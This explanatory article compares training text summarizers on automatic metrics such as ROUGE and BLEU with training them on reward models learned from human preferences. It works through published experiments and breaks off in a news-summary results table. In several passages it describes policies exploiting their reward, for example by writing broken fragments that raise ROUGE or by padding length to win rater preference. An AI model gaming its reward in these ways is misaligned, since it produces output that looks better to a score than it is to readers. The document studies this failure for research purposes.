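# Does human feedback outperform automated metrics for training language models? The evidence from summarization and its limits

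## What is being compared when human feedback is set against an automatic metric?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next token of a text (a word or a piece of a word), so it can write by producing one token after another. Training on a large body of text makes it fluent. To make it write good summaries, developers train it further, which requires a way to tell good summaries from poor ones. People can judge summaries by reading them, but training may require judging a million summaries, so in practice a program has to do it.

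For years that program was usually an automatic metric, a fixed procedure that counts how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. In 2019 and 2020 researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere instead asked people, here called raters, which of several summaries was best, trained a second model to predict their answers, and used that model's output as the score. The field calls this training from human feedback. Comparing it with automatic metrics mostly means comparing the two scores and the models trained on each.

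### How ROUGE and BLEU score a text

ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin developed in the early 2000s, is a family of metrics that compare a candidate summary with a reference summary, a human-written one that serves as the model answer. ROUGE-1 counts shared words. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L takes the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Dividing the count by the size of the reference gives recall, and dividing it by the size of the candidate gives precision. Lin's emphasis was on recall, but many researchers report an even balance of the two, the F1 score:

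F1 = 2 × matches ÷ (units in the candidate + units in the reference)

Take the reference "the dog bit the man" and two candidates:

| Candidate | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the man bit the dog | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| a man was bitten by his dog | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |

"The man bit the dog" has the same five words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 score is perfect. Three of its four adjacent pairs match ("the man", "bit the", "the dog"), and the longest common subsequence is "the … bit the", three words out of five. The other candidate has seven words and shares only "man" and "dog" with the reference, which gives a ROUGE-1 score of 2 × 2 ÷ (7 + 5), or 0.33. It shares no adjacent pair, and ROUGE-L counts only one of the two matching words because they come in the opposite order. The sentence that reverses the event therefore outscores the accurate paraphrase on all three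 variants, because ROUGE measures word overlap and cannot detect who bit whom. The example is contrived and doesn't show how often this happens in real summaries, where heavy overlap tends to go with covering the same facts.

ROUGE scores also depend on the software used to compute them. The documentation for a ROUGE package hosted by the Chromium browser project gives "the cat sat" a ROUGE-1 score of 0.75 against "the cat sat on the mat". The evenly balanced formula above gives 0.67. So it is safer to compare ROUGE scores within a paper than across papers.

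BLEU, a metric for machine translation, takes the share of the candidate's single words, pairs, triples and four-word sequences that also occur in one or more reference translations, and combines the four shares in a geometric mean. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, introduced it at IBM in 2002 and added a brevity penalty, which lowers the score of a text shorter than its references:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

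BP = 1 if the candidate is longer than the reference, otherwise e^(1 − reference length ÷ candidate length)

Each p is a clipped share, meaning that a word or sequence is counted as a match no more often than it occurs in a single reference. For example, a candidate that repeats "the" seven times scores two sevenths for single words against "the cat is on the mat", instead of the seven sevenths it would score without clipping. Neither candidate in the table shares a three-word sequence with its reference, so plain BLEU gives both zero. Programmers who score single texts add a small correction to avoid such zeros.

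Papineni and colleagues built BLEU so that developers could rank translation systems cheaply and often. They wrote that it needs to match human judgement only as an average over a test corpus, and that its scores on individual sentences would often differ from people's. In *Bleu*, a report version from a year earlier, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2001) granted that people appreciate some subtleties and stylistic variations better than machines do, but expected these effects to remain relatively small. Training demands more of a metric than ranking does, because it adjusts a model according to the score of each single output. Random errors in those scores may still average out over many adjustments, but systematic errors do not, since the model can shift its writing toward whatever the metric overrates.

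### Three ways to train a summarizer

The simplest way to train a model to summarize is supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate reference summaries. The developer adjusts the model to make each token of the reference more probable, given the source text and the tokens before it, without using any measure of quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI experiment at the centre of this debate, lists several drawbacks. The training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from an unlucky choice among synonyms. It also pushes the model to reproduce poor references along with good ones. Finally, the model is trained to continue human-written text, but in use it has to continue its own, which may drift away from its training data.

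A developer who has a score can use reinforcement learning instead. The model, now called the policy, generates a summary, a program scores it, and an algorithm raises the probability of summaries that scored well and lowers that of the others. If the score is ROUGE, the program needs a reference for every training text but no further human work. A developer can directly calculate how a small change in the model would alter the probability of a given reference, but not how it would alter ROUGE, which counts matching words in finished text. The algorithm therefore has to sample summaries and observe their scores.

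The human-feedback method keeps the reinforcement learning but replaces the metric's score with one based on human comparisons. For each Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues gathered summaries from the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the post's own author, and raters chose the better of two. An earlier paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), gave raters four options at a time so that they could judge more summaries for each text they read. Both teams collected choices rather than numerical ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had found in early trials that people struggled to rate consistently on an absolute scale.

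Next comes the reward model. In the 2020 experiment it starts from a summarizer trained by imitation, to which the developers add a final layer that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a source text x and a summary y. Training minimizes this loss over the collected comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

Here σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. In the loss, σ converts the gap between two scores into a predicted probability that the rater chose the higher-scored summary. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. At a gap of 1, the loss is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scored summary and 1.31 if the rater chose the other one, in which case training narrows the gap. If raters split 73 to 27 over some kind of pair, the average loss is lowest at a gap of 1.

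The four-option version works the same way, with the probability of choosing a summary equal to e^r for that summary divided by the sum of e^r over all four. With two options this reduces to the formula above. (The 2019 paper prints its loss without the minus sign.)

The score is thus on a log-odds scale, which gives it a definite meaning, but a narrower one than "quality". Stiennon and colleagues use it that way when they report that the reference summaries they filtered out, for length and other reasons, scored more than 0.5 lower on average than those they kept. A gap of 0.5 puts the odds of a rater preferring the lower-scoring summary at about 1 to 1.6, or 38%. A large gap means that raters choose reliably between two summaries, but not necessarily that one is much better, since a small blemish that every reader notices also produces reliable choices. Only the gaps between scores are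 meaningful, since adding 10 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. This is why Stiennon and colleagues could shift the scale so that reference summaries average zero. Their predecessors also rescaled the scores to a fixed spread, after which a gap of 1 no longer corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred.

Finally the policy trains by reinforcement learning, on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

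R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) ÷ π₀(y|x) ]

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives to the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability that its starting model gave, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing, and it keeps the summaries similar to those on which the reward model trained, where its forecasts have some support.

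How tight this leash is depends on β. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 in their main runs, so it takes a log ratio of 20 to cost one point of reward. Over a summary of 48 tokens, that is the ratio that results when each token becomes, on average, about 1.5 times as probable as before. One can also write down the policy that would maximize R exactly, a formula that Ziegler and colleagues use to check their training:

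π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x, y) ÷ β)

Suppose two summaries start out equally probable and differ by one point of reward. The reward model predicts that about 73 in 100 raters would prefer the higher-scored one, but at β = 0.05 the ideal policy would favour it by e^20 to 1, or nearly 500 million to one. Actual training stops short of this optimum, but it still pushes the policy towards almost always choosing the summary that a moderate majority of raters would prefer.

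### Where the human judgement enters

The policy never optimizes human judgement itself in this procedure. Ziegler and colleagues state that the human data serves only to train the reward model. Raters never looked at most of the summaries that shaped the policy. Stiennon and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons and then ran a million episodes of reinforcement learning, each with a generated summary and a score. The largest runs in the 2019 experiment used 60,000 human labels and two million episodes.

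The comparison is between two computed scores, one of which researchers have fitted to human choices. Both depend on human work, since people wrote the references that ROUGE needs and made the comparisons that the reward model needs. ROUGE compares the summary with the reference and does not use the source text, so it cannot measure whether a statement missing from the reference is true to the source. The reward model takes the source text and the summary but not the reference. In principle it can penalize an invented fact without help from a reference, provided that raters noticed such errors and the model learned the pattern from their choices.

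Ziegler and colleagues measured how much a policy loses by training on a reward model instead of the true target, in a case where they knew the target. They replaced the human raters with a classifier that scores how positive a product review is, and labeled whichever continuation of a text scored higher as the preferred one. Training on a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 of these labels worked nearly as well as training directly on the classifier. This is encouraging for the method, but the classifier's labels were consistent and free of errors caused by haste or misreading. A reward model fitted to human choices also learns the raters' inconsistencies and errors.

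### Three separate claims

Stiennon and colleagues make three claims that retellings often run together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that a reward model predicts raters' preferences better than ROUGE does. Researchers can test this without training a policy. They take pairs of summaries that raters have already judged, score them with both the reward model and ROUGE, and count how often each gives the higher score to the summary the rater chose. Random guessing would pick that summary half the time.

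Another claim is that optimizing the reward model yields better summaries than optimizing ROUGE. A clean test needs two runs that differ only in the score they optimize. If the reward model predicts human preferences better than ROUGE does, this result is likely but not guaranteed, because researchers measure prediction on summaries that existing models write, while optimization seeks out summaries with unusually high scores, where either score may be least reliable. The 2020 experiment made this comparison using best-of-N selection, which draws many summaries from one model and keeps the highest-scoring one. It did not include a second policy trained on ROUGE by reinforcement learning.

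The method became famous for the claim that training on a reward model beats imitation, a comparison that doesn't involve ROUGE. A policy might beat an imitator because the human feedback was good, or because reinforcement learning on any passable score would have helped, and a comparison with imitation alone can't separate these explanations. Even a large win over imitation is therefore weak evidence about how human feedback compares with automatic metrics.

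Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested the routes side by side in *BLEUBERI*, for models that answer general instructions. They trained the same base models on the same 5,000 prompts by imitation, by reinforcement learning on BLEU, and by the same reinforcement learning algorithm on a reward model with 8 billion parameters. For two of the base models they added a run with random numbers as the reward, which shows how much the algorithm achieves without any information about quality. They concede that imitation and reinforcement learning optimize so differently that a completely fair comparison between them is hard. The comparison between BLEU and the reward model does not have that problem, and it is the one that bears on whether human feedback outperforms a metric.

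### Who judges the result

The way summaries are judged can change which training method comes out ahead. Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained only from raters' choices with one trained by imitation. They used two datasets, TL;DR, which pairs Reddit posts with the posters' own short summaries, and CNN/DM, which pairs CNN and Daily Mail articles with the sites' bullet-point highlights. The imitation policy had the higher average across the three ROUGE variants, on a scale of 0 to 100, with 11.9 against 11.2 on TL;DR and 31.1 against 28.7 on CNN/DM. But raters preferred the other policy on 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles.

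Neither ROUGE nor the human raters provided a neutral comparison. ROUGE measures closeness to reference summaries, and the imitator had trained on reference summaries. The raters came from the same company and followed the same instructions as the people whose choices had trained the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues call this kind of evaluation "perilous". A high preference rate shows that the policy has adapted to the raters, but it doesn't establish whether their choices capture what anybody wanted from a summary.

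In the 2020 experiment, Stiennon and colleagues tried to reduce the circularity by setting a standard that did not come from the hired raters. They defined a good summary as one that, in the researchers' own judgement, faithfully conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary, and they checked the raters' choices against their own. This gives a few researchers the final say, which is an improvement if they read more carefully than raters who are paid to work through many summaries.

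The two biases are not equally serious, because summaries are written for people to read, which gives human judgments more authority than a word count. But if raters rely on a shortcut, such as favouring longer summaries or sentences they can quickly find in the source, the reward model learns the shortcut and the policy exploits it. The raters who judge the result then apply the same shortcut, so the preference rate rises as it would if the summaries had improved.

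## Why did training summarizers on ROUGE disappoint?

By 2017 ROUGE was the usual score for comparing summarizers, and some researchers had begun to train on it. CNN/DM gave them about 287,000 training articles with reference summaries. Developers had already optimized their systems for ROUGE in the Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarization contests in the 2000s. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) recounts that these systems' ROUGE scores became indistinguishable from those of human-written summaries, but human judges found hardly any improvement.

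### The highest scores and the least readable summaries

At Salesforce Research, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a summarizer on CNN/DM in three ways. One model learned only by imitation. Another started from the imitation model and continued with reinforcement learning, with ROUGE-L as the reward. At each step it wrote two summaries of the same article, one by random sampling and one by always taking the most probable next word. The algorithm made the sampled summary more probable if it had the higher ROUGE-L score of the two, and less probable if it had the lower. The remaining model combined both methods by minimizing a weighted sum of the two losses:

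loss = γ × (reinforcement learning loss) + (1 − γ) × (imitation loss)

Paulus and colleagues set γ to 0.9984. This doesn't mean that imitation hardly mattered, because γ partly corrects for the difference in size between the two losses.

They then recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to judge summaries of 100 test articles. The raters saw each article with its reference summary and the models' summaries side by side, without knowing which was which. Five raters scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and for relevance, meaning how well it captured the important parts of the article. The ROUGE scores below are for the whole test set.

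| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained purely on the ROUGE reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but the lowest human ratings on both scales. Its most common fault was writing short, broken-off sentences towards the end. One summary, of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button, starts well but then becomes "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." That summary scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the imitation model's summary of the same article scored 42.

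Such fragments can raise the F1 score, which is 2m ÷ (c + r) for m matches, a candidate of length c and a reference of length r. Adding a word that has probability p of producing another match changes the expected score to 2(m + p) ÷ (c + r + 1). The expected score rises whenever p is greater than m ÷ (c + r), which is half the current score. At a ROUGE-L score of 39, adding any word with more than about a one-in-five chance of extending the match therefore raises the expected score, whether or not the word finishes a sentence. Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward and found that the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length, often ending abruptly.

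In the combined model, the imitation loss counteracts this, because a model that drifts into fragments assigns lower probability to the human-written references. The KL penalty that Stiennon and colleagues later used has a similar effect. The model trained only on ROUGE had no such constraint, so its failure does not show how ROUGE would have performed as a reward under the conditions OpenAI used with its reward model. The combined model also scored about 0.3 points above the imitation model on both scales. These gaps are small, and Paulus and colleagues report no significance test for them, but the ratings give no reason to think that ROUGE did harm when combined with imitation.

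### Letting ROUGE choose the content but not the words

Another way to protect readability is to use the reward to train only the choice of sentences, not their wording. In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, Chen and Bansal (2018) used one network, the extractor, to pick sentences from the article and another, the rewriter, to shorten and paraphrase each of them. They trained the rewriter by imitation and then froze it, so reinforcement learning could still lead the extractor to pick the wrong sentences but couldn't teach the rewriter to write fragments. For each sentence picked, the extractor received the ROUGE-L score of the rewritten version against the corresponding sentence of the reference. It received nothing for sentences beyond the number in the reference, and when it chose to stop it received the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary.

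For each of 100 CNN/DM articles, three raters compared the summary from Chen and Bansal's system with one from a well-known 2017 system by Abigail See and colleagues. Chen and Bansal's system won on relevance by 137 judgements to 120, with 43 ties, and on readability by 133 to 128, with 39 ties. These leads are narrow. Even if raters had no preference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for relevance about three times in ten, setting ties aside. The two systems also differ in much more than the reward, and Chen and Bansal did not have raters compare their system with a version that lacked the ROUGE training. The result is therefore weak evidence that ROUGE training improved the summaries. It is better evidence that such training need not ruin them, since raters found the new system at least as readable as the older one, whereas Paulus and colleagues had seen readability collapse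 when they trained on ROUGE.

### Ranking systems and ranking summaries

ROUGE's good reputation rested largely on its record in ranking whole systems, which is an easier task than ranking single summaries. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) sets out the two ways of measuring how well a metric agrees with human ratings:

- **System-level correlation:** average each system's metric scores over all the articles, do the same with its human ratings, and correlate the two sets of averages across systems.
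- **Summary-level correlation:** for each article, correlate the metric scores of the different systems' summaries with their human ratings, then average these correlations over the articles.

A metric can do perfectly on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that raters give system A a 1, system B a 2 and system C a 3 on each of four articles, and that a metric scores the same summaries as follows:

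| | A | B | C | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Article 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.0 |
| Article 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Article 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Average score | 1.75 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.0 |

The system-level correlation is 1.0 because the systems' average scores are in the right order and evenly spaced. The summary-level correlation, the mean of the four article correlations, is only 0.25. Averaging shrinks random errors. If a metric's random error is typically 10 points on a single summary, the error in its average over 100 articles is typically about 1 point.

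Real data often show the same gap. *What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) covers 1,500 summaries by ten models. The correlations of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L with human judgement are 0.78, 0.73 and 0.52 across systems, but only 0.40, 0.32 and 0.32 across individual summaries. Even the system-level figures depend on which systems are compared. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), Deutsch, Dror and Roth restricted the calculation to pairs of systems whose scores differ by the small margins usual in practice, and their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgement fell to nearly zero.

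Reinforcement learning relies on scores for single outputs, where ROUGE is usually weaker. Chaganty and colleagues found that in question answering, where correctness is easier to judge than the quality of a summary, ROUGE's errors were mostly on good outputs. Raters judged 1,100 of 1,455 distinct answers correct, but about three quarters of those correct answers had a ROUGE-L score below 0.5, usually because they were worded differently from the reference. Wrong answers rarely scored above 0.5. A low score was therefore weak evidence that an answer was bad, and a model that already writes well gets little useful guidance from such a metric.

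### A reward learned from 2,500 rated summaries

Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured the problem for summarization and then tried to fix it. They used ratings that Chaganty and colleagues had collected for 500 CNN/DM articles. Each article had a reference summary and one summary from each of four systems, two of them built by Paulus and colleagues. Raters had scored each summary's overall quality on a three-point scale. Böhm and colleagues coded the scores from −1 to 1 and averaged them for each summary.

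At summary level, the Spearman correlation (which compares rankings) between ROUGE and these ratings was 0.26 to 0.29, depending on the ROUGE variant. BLEU did about as well, at 0.26 to 0.32. Böhm and colleagues also measured how many of the summaries each metric classed as good were good. They defined a good summary as one with an average rating of at least 0.5 that was also among the top two of the five for its article. Of the summaries ROUGE classed as good, 39 to 41% met this definition, and none of the twelve metrics reached 50%. Ties aside, at most two of an article's five summaries can be good by this definition, so picking at random would be right at most 40% of the time, and less often if many articles had only one good summary or none.

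Noise in the ratings accounts for some of the low correlation but not most of it. Chaganty and colleagues estimated that raters' disagreement about a summary's overall quality had as much variance as the underlying quality itself. If two raters scored each summary, a perfect metric would still correlate with their average at about 0.8. (Böhm and colleagues give the number of raters per summary as five, while Chaganty and colleagues mention two or three.)

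What the raters judged matters more. Chaganty and colleagues had collected ratings of language quality and left ratings of content selection for future work. ROUGE measures shared content, so their test put it at a disadvantage. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, ran a test that favours ROUGE. They took summaries of 100 CNN/DM articles by 25 systems, split each reference into about ten short facts, and had four workers mark which facts they could infer from each summary. On single summaries, the ROUGE metrics agreed with these human scores better than any other metric they tried. For summaries made of copied sentences, most metrics agreed with the human scores better on single summaries than on systems. But the facts came from the same references that ROUGE uses, so the human scores measured how well a summary covered its reference.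 A good summary with a different selection of facts would have scored badly with both the workers and ROUGE.

The two results are consistent if ROUGE is a fair measure of whether a summary has the reference's content but a poor measure of how well it is written. That would also explain the ratings in the 2017 experiment, where training on ROUGE lowered relevance by 0.8 points and readability by 2.6.

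Böhm and colleagues then used the same ratings to train a reward model that, like OpenAI's, needs no reference summary. The best version passed the article and the summary through BERT, a language model already trained by Google on a large body of text, and fed the result to a small network that learned from the ratings. The network trained on the ten pairs formed by each article's five summaries, with the same formula that OpenAI used for its comparisons. On ratings held out from training, the model's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.51 with the ratings, and 56% of the summaries it classed as good had been rated good.

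This improvement needed both a strong language model and human ratings. When Böhm and colleagues replaced BERT with older ways of representing text, models trained on the same ratings reached correlations of only 0.32 to 0.40. BERT reached 0.31 when it was used without the ratings, to measure how similar a summary is to its reference. There is also reason for caution about the 0.51 because the held-out summaries came from the same five sources as the training summaries, so a reward model could do well partly by recognizing the style of a system that raters usually disliked. Chaganty and colleagues wrote that, in their experience, learned metrics had trouble with systems other than those they were trained on.

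### Training on the learned reward

The more important test was whether a policy trained on the learned reward would write better summaries. Böhm and colleagues took Chen and Bansal's system and trained its extractor on their learned reward instead of ROUGE, keeping the same rewriter. They capped the new version's summaries at about 1.2 times the reference length to roughly match the original system's. Three people rated both versions' summaries of 20 articles from 1 to 3, considering whether the summaries were informative, concise, grammatical and faithful to the article.

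| Reward | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Mean rating | Articles where it was rated higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 40.9 | 17.8 | 38.5 | 1.75 | 3 of 20 |
| Learned from ratings | 39.2 | 17.4 | 37.5 | 2.20 | 15 of 20 |

The difference in ratings is statistically significant (p = 0.0057) even with so few articles. Part of it came from repetition, since six summaries from the ROUGE-trained version contained redundant sentences, compared with two from the other. Preventing ROUGE from affecting the wording therefore did not prevent every fault. The comparison is close to a clean test of the two rewards. It also avoids much of the circularity in OpenAI's evaluations, because the judges used broader criteria and were not the crowd workers whose ratings had trained the reward. Its main weakness is its small size. With three judges and 20 articles, it can show that one reward was better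 in this system, but not how much better it would be elsewhere.

Böhm and colleagues ran another evaluation, with 30 articles and five raters, of summaries made only of copied sentences. Their own system, trained on the learned reward, averaged 2.52 out of 3. Of the two systems trained on ROUGE, Refresh averaged 2.27 and Chen and Bansal's extractor, without the rewriter, averaged 1.66. This is weaker evidence about the rewards, because the three systems work differently. The learned-reward system trains afresh on every article it summarizes, and Böhm and colleagues gave it a bonus for picking any of the article's first three sentences. The wide gap between Refresh and the extractor shows how much a system's design can matter even when the type of reward is the same. The extractor had higher ROUGE scores than Refresh despite its lower ratings, and Böhm and colleagues attribute those higher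 scores to its longer summaries.

### An automatic reward that did better than ROUGE

In the same year, Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) tried a different kind of automatic metric in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*, based on the idea that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article. A program makes each question by blanking out a name, such as that of a person or place, in a sentence from the article. A question-answering model then reads only the summary and tries to fill in the blank. One score measures how far the model's answers overlap with the right ones, and another is the probability it gives the right answer. Neither score needs a reference summary, though the question-answering model had learned from questions and answers that people wrote.

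In the ratings from the 2017 Salesforce experiment, the probability score had a Spearman correlation of 0.33 with readability and 0.31 with relevance, compared with 0.13 and 0.18 for ROUGE-L. ROUGE-L's low correlation with relevance is evidence against the view that ROUGE is at least good at measuring content. But a third of the summaries came from the model trained on ROUGE. Training had raised that model's ROUGE scores without improving its summaries, which would lower the correlation.

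Scialom and colleagues then added reinforcement learning to an imitation-trained summarizer, with either ROUGE-L alone or a sum of ROUGE-L and the two question-answering scores as the reward. In one version of the sum the three parts had equal weights. In another, Scialom and colleagues fitted the weights to some of the human ratings from 2017. Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles from 1 to 10:

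| Training | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| Plus ROUGE-L reward | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Plus ROUGE-L and question answering, equal weights | 5.94 | 6.34 |
| Plus ROUGE-L and question answering, fitted weights | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The equal-weight reward was not fitted to human ratings, but it still gave far better results than ROUGE alone. Compared with imitation, it made the summaries more relevant but less readable. The fitted weights, which gave ROUGE-L a smaller share of the total, recovered nearly all of the lost readability and kept most of the gain in relevance. A small amount of human judgement therefore helped here too, although it set only three weights. Even the equal-weight reward depended partly on human ratings, because Scialom and colleagues had chosen its three scores for how well they together predicted the 2017 ratings.

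The comparison with ROUGE alone may also be confounded by a difference in γ, which sets how much weight the loss gives to imitation. The two question-answering runs used a γ of 0.5, while Scialom and colleagues describe the ROUGE run as consistent with the 2017 experiment, which used 0.9984. If the ROUGE run used that value too, imitation had a weight of 0.0016 in it and 0.5 in the others, which could explain some of the collapse in readability. This would not affect the comparison between equal and fitted weights, because those two runs used the same γ.

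Even with these reservations, the experiment is early evidence that the problem was ROUGE more than automatic scoring in general. It doesn't show that question answering can replace human ratings as a source of reward. The question-answering metric had a correlation of about 0.3 with human ratings, compared with 0.51 for the reward that Böhm and colleagues learned, but the two figures can't be compared directly because they come from different summaries and different kinds of rating. Neither team trained a policy on the other's reward.

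## What did OpenAI's 2020 summarization experiment find?

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used a learned reward on a far larger scale than Böhm and colleagues had a year earlier. Böhm's team had 2,500 rated summaries, whereas the OpenAI team hired and trained its own raters and collected 64,832 comparisons. It used these to train policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Raters preferred the policies' summaries to human-written ones. It is hard to tell how much of this preference came from human feedback, because the policies' summaries were also longer and the human-written ones were often poor.

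### Posts, summaries and comparisons

The full TL;DR dataset holds about three million Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, follow-ups to earlier posts, posts of more than 512 tokens, and posts on topics such as suicide. They kept only posts from forums that an ordinary reader can follow. That left 287,790 posts for reinforcement learning, which needs no reference summaries. For supervised fine-tuning, they used only the 123,169 posts whose reference summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, or roughly 18 to 36 words. They held out about 5% of the posts.

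The team deliberately chose a narrow range of lengths to limit how far length could sway a rater and to make the references overlap in length with the policies' summaries, which tend towards the upper limit. The team needed this overlap to compare the two at equal length.

Each feedback policy started from a supervised baseline of the same size, which the team had fine-tuned on the reference summaries, so the difference between the two models shows what the additional training with feedback added. The team also fine-tuned a supervised model with 13 billion parameters, which gives some idea of whether a larger model can make up for the lack of feedback.

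The team collected the comparisons in batches during the project and lists about 28,000 that set a reference summary against a model's. The main measure of success uses the same kind of comparison. It is the share of held-out posts for which raters prefer the policy's summary to the reference. The reward model thus had many examples of what raters dislike about Reddit users' summaries, and training could steer the policy away from those faults. This is legitimate because the test posts were new, but it fits the policy closely to this particular comparison.

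### What raters preferred

Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The two models were not compared directly in this test, but if raters' choices follow the log-odds formula behind the reward model, they would choose the small feedback policy's summary over the large supervised model's about 67% of the time. Raters preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy's summaries to the references about 70% of the time.

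The supervised models were trained to imitate summaries written by Reddit users, and a perfect imitator would win only half of its comparisons with those summaries. A larger model imitates its examples more closely, including the bad ones, so there is no obvious way to reach a 61% win rate through size alone.

One small flaw in the comparison favours the feedback policies. Stiennon and colleagues trained the supervised Reddit baselines at lower numerical precision than the other models, and they admit in a footnote that they forgot to correct this before the human evaluations. They estimate that higher precision would have helped the baselines about as much as a size increase of less than 20%. This hardly matters, since a tenfold increase in size did not close the gap.

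Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A 7 for coverage meant the summary included everything important for understanding the situation. A summary with any statement that was not in the post, however minor, could score at most 5 for accuracy. The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy received a 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. It beat the supervised model on all four scales, with the largest gain in coverage. Every model scored high on coherence, which left little room for improvement.

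A randomly drawn example shows the difference in coverage. An 18-year-old describes several dates with a girl from his class and asks whether she sees them as a couple. The supervised model only repeated the title of his post, which says he doesn't know how to read the relationship, and scored 2 overall and 2 for coverage. The feedback policy mentioned the three dates, his sense that she did not want a conventional relationship, and his question, and it scored 7 on every scale. The reference summary scored 6 overall and only 4 for accuracy, although he wrote it himself. One likely reason is that it calls the feelings "obviously mutual", which the post gives good reason to doubt.

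The references were lines that Reddit users added to the end of their posts. These users weren't trying to meet a research team's standard for a faithful summary, and fewer than a quarter of the references received the top mark. Beating them is an achievement for a model that trained on them, but it doesn't mean the model writes better summaries than a person who sets out to write a good one.

### How much of the gain was length?

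Longer summaries can cover more, and the feedback policies wrote longer ones than the Reddit users did. Stiennon and colleagues estimated the effect with a logistic regression, a statistical model that predicts which of two summaries a rater will choose. They gave it two kinds of information, the policies that wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths. In its simplest form such a model is:

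log odds(A preferred to B) = q(A) − q(B) + c × log(length of A ÷ length of B)

q is each policy's fitted strength, and c measures how much raters favour length. If two summaries are equally long, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the last term disappears. Setting that term to zero therefore gives an estimate of how often raters would prefer policy A if its summaries were the same length as B's.

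Correcting for length lowers the rate at which the feedback policies' summaries were preferred to the references by about 5 points, to about 65% for the larger policy. Length matters more in the comparison with supervised learning, where it explains about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback policy and the supervised model of the same size.

This is a statistical adjustment, and the team did not test a policy trained to write shorter summaries. The formula also assumes that extra length helps every policy equally. The team's later scores for news summaries give reason to doubt this, since an extra 100 characters went with a gain of 0.14 points for human-written references but 1.28 points for the smaller feedback policy. A cruder check that doesn't need this assumption supports the conclusion. When the team grouped Reddit summaries by length, the larger feedback policy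 beat both the supervised model and the references at every length.

Whether to correct for length depends on what one wants from a summary. The team aimed for the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens, and using the full allowance to convey more serves that goal. A reader who values brevity would object to the extra words. Stiennon and colleagues call the trade-off between length and coverage an arbitrary decision, and they report results with and without the correction.

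### From relationship advice to the news

About two thirds of the posts concern relationships. The forum r/relationships supplied 54% of the training set, while r/books supplied 161 posts and r/Cooking 114. A policy could do well on this dataset by learning what to mention when somebody describes a quarrel with a boyfriend, without learning to summarize well in general.

Stiennon and colleagues tested the Reddit-trained policies on news articles from CNN/DM without any further training. The policies' summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news, which made direct comparisons awkward, so raters scored each summary from 1 to 7 instead.

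| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B model, no fine-tuning, examples in its prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation on CNN/DM | 300 | 5.40 |
| CNN/DM reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, an 11B model, imitation on CNN/DM | 316 | 5.92 |
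| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

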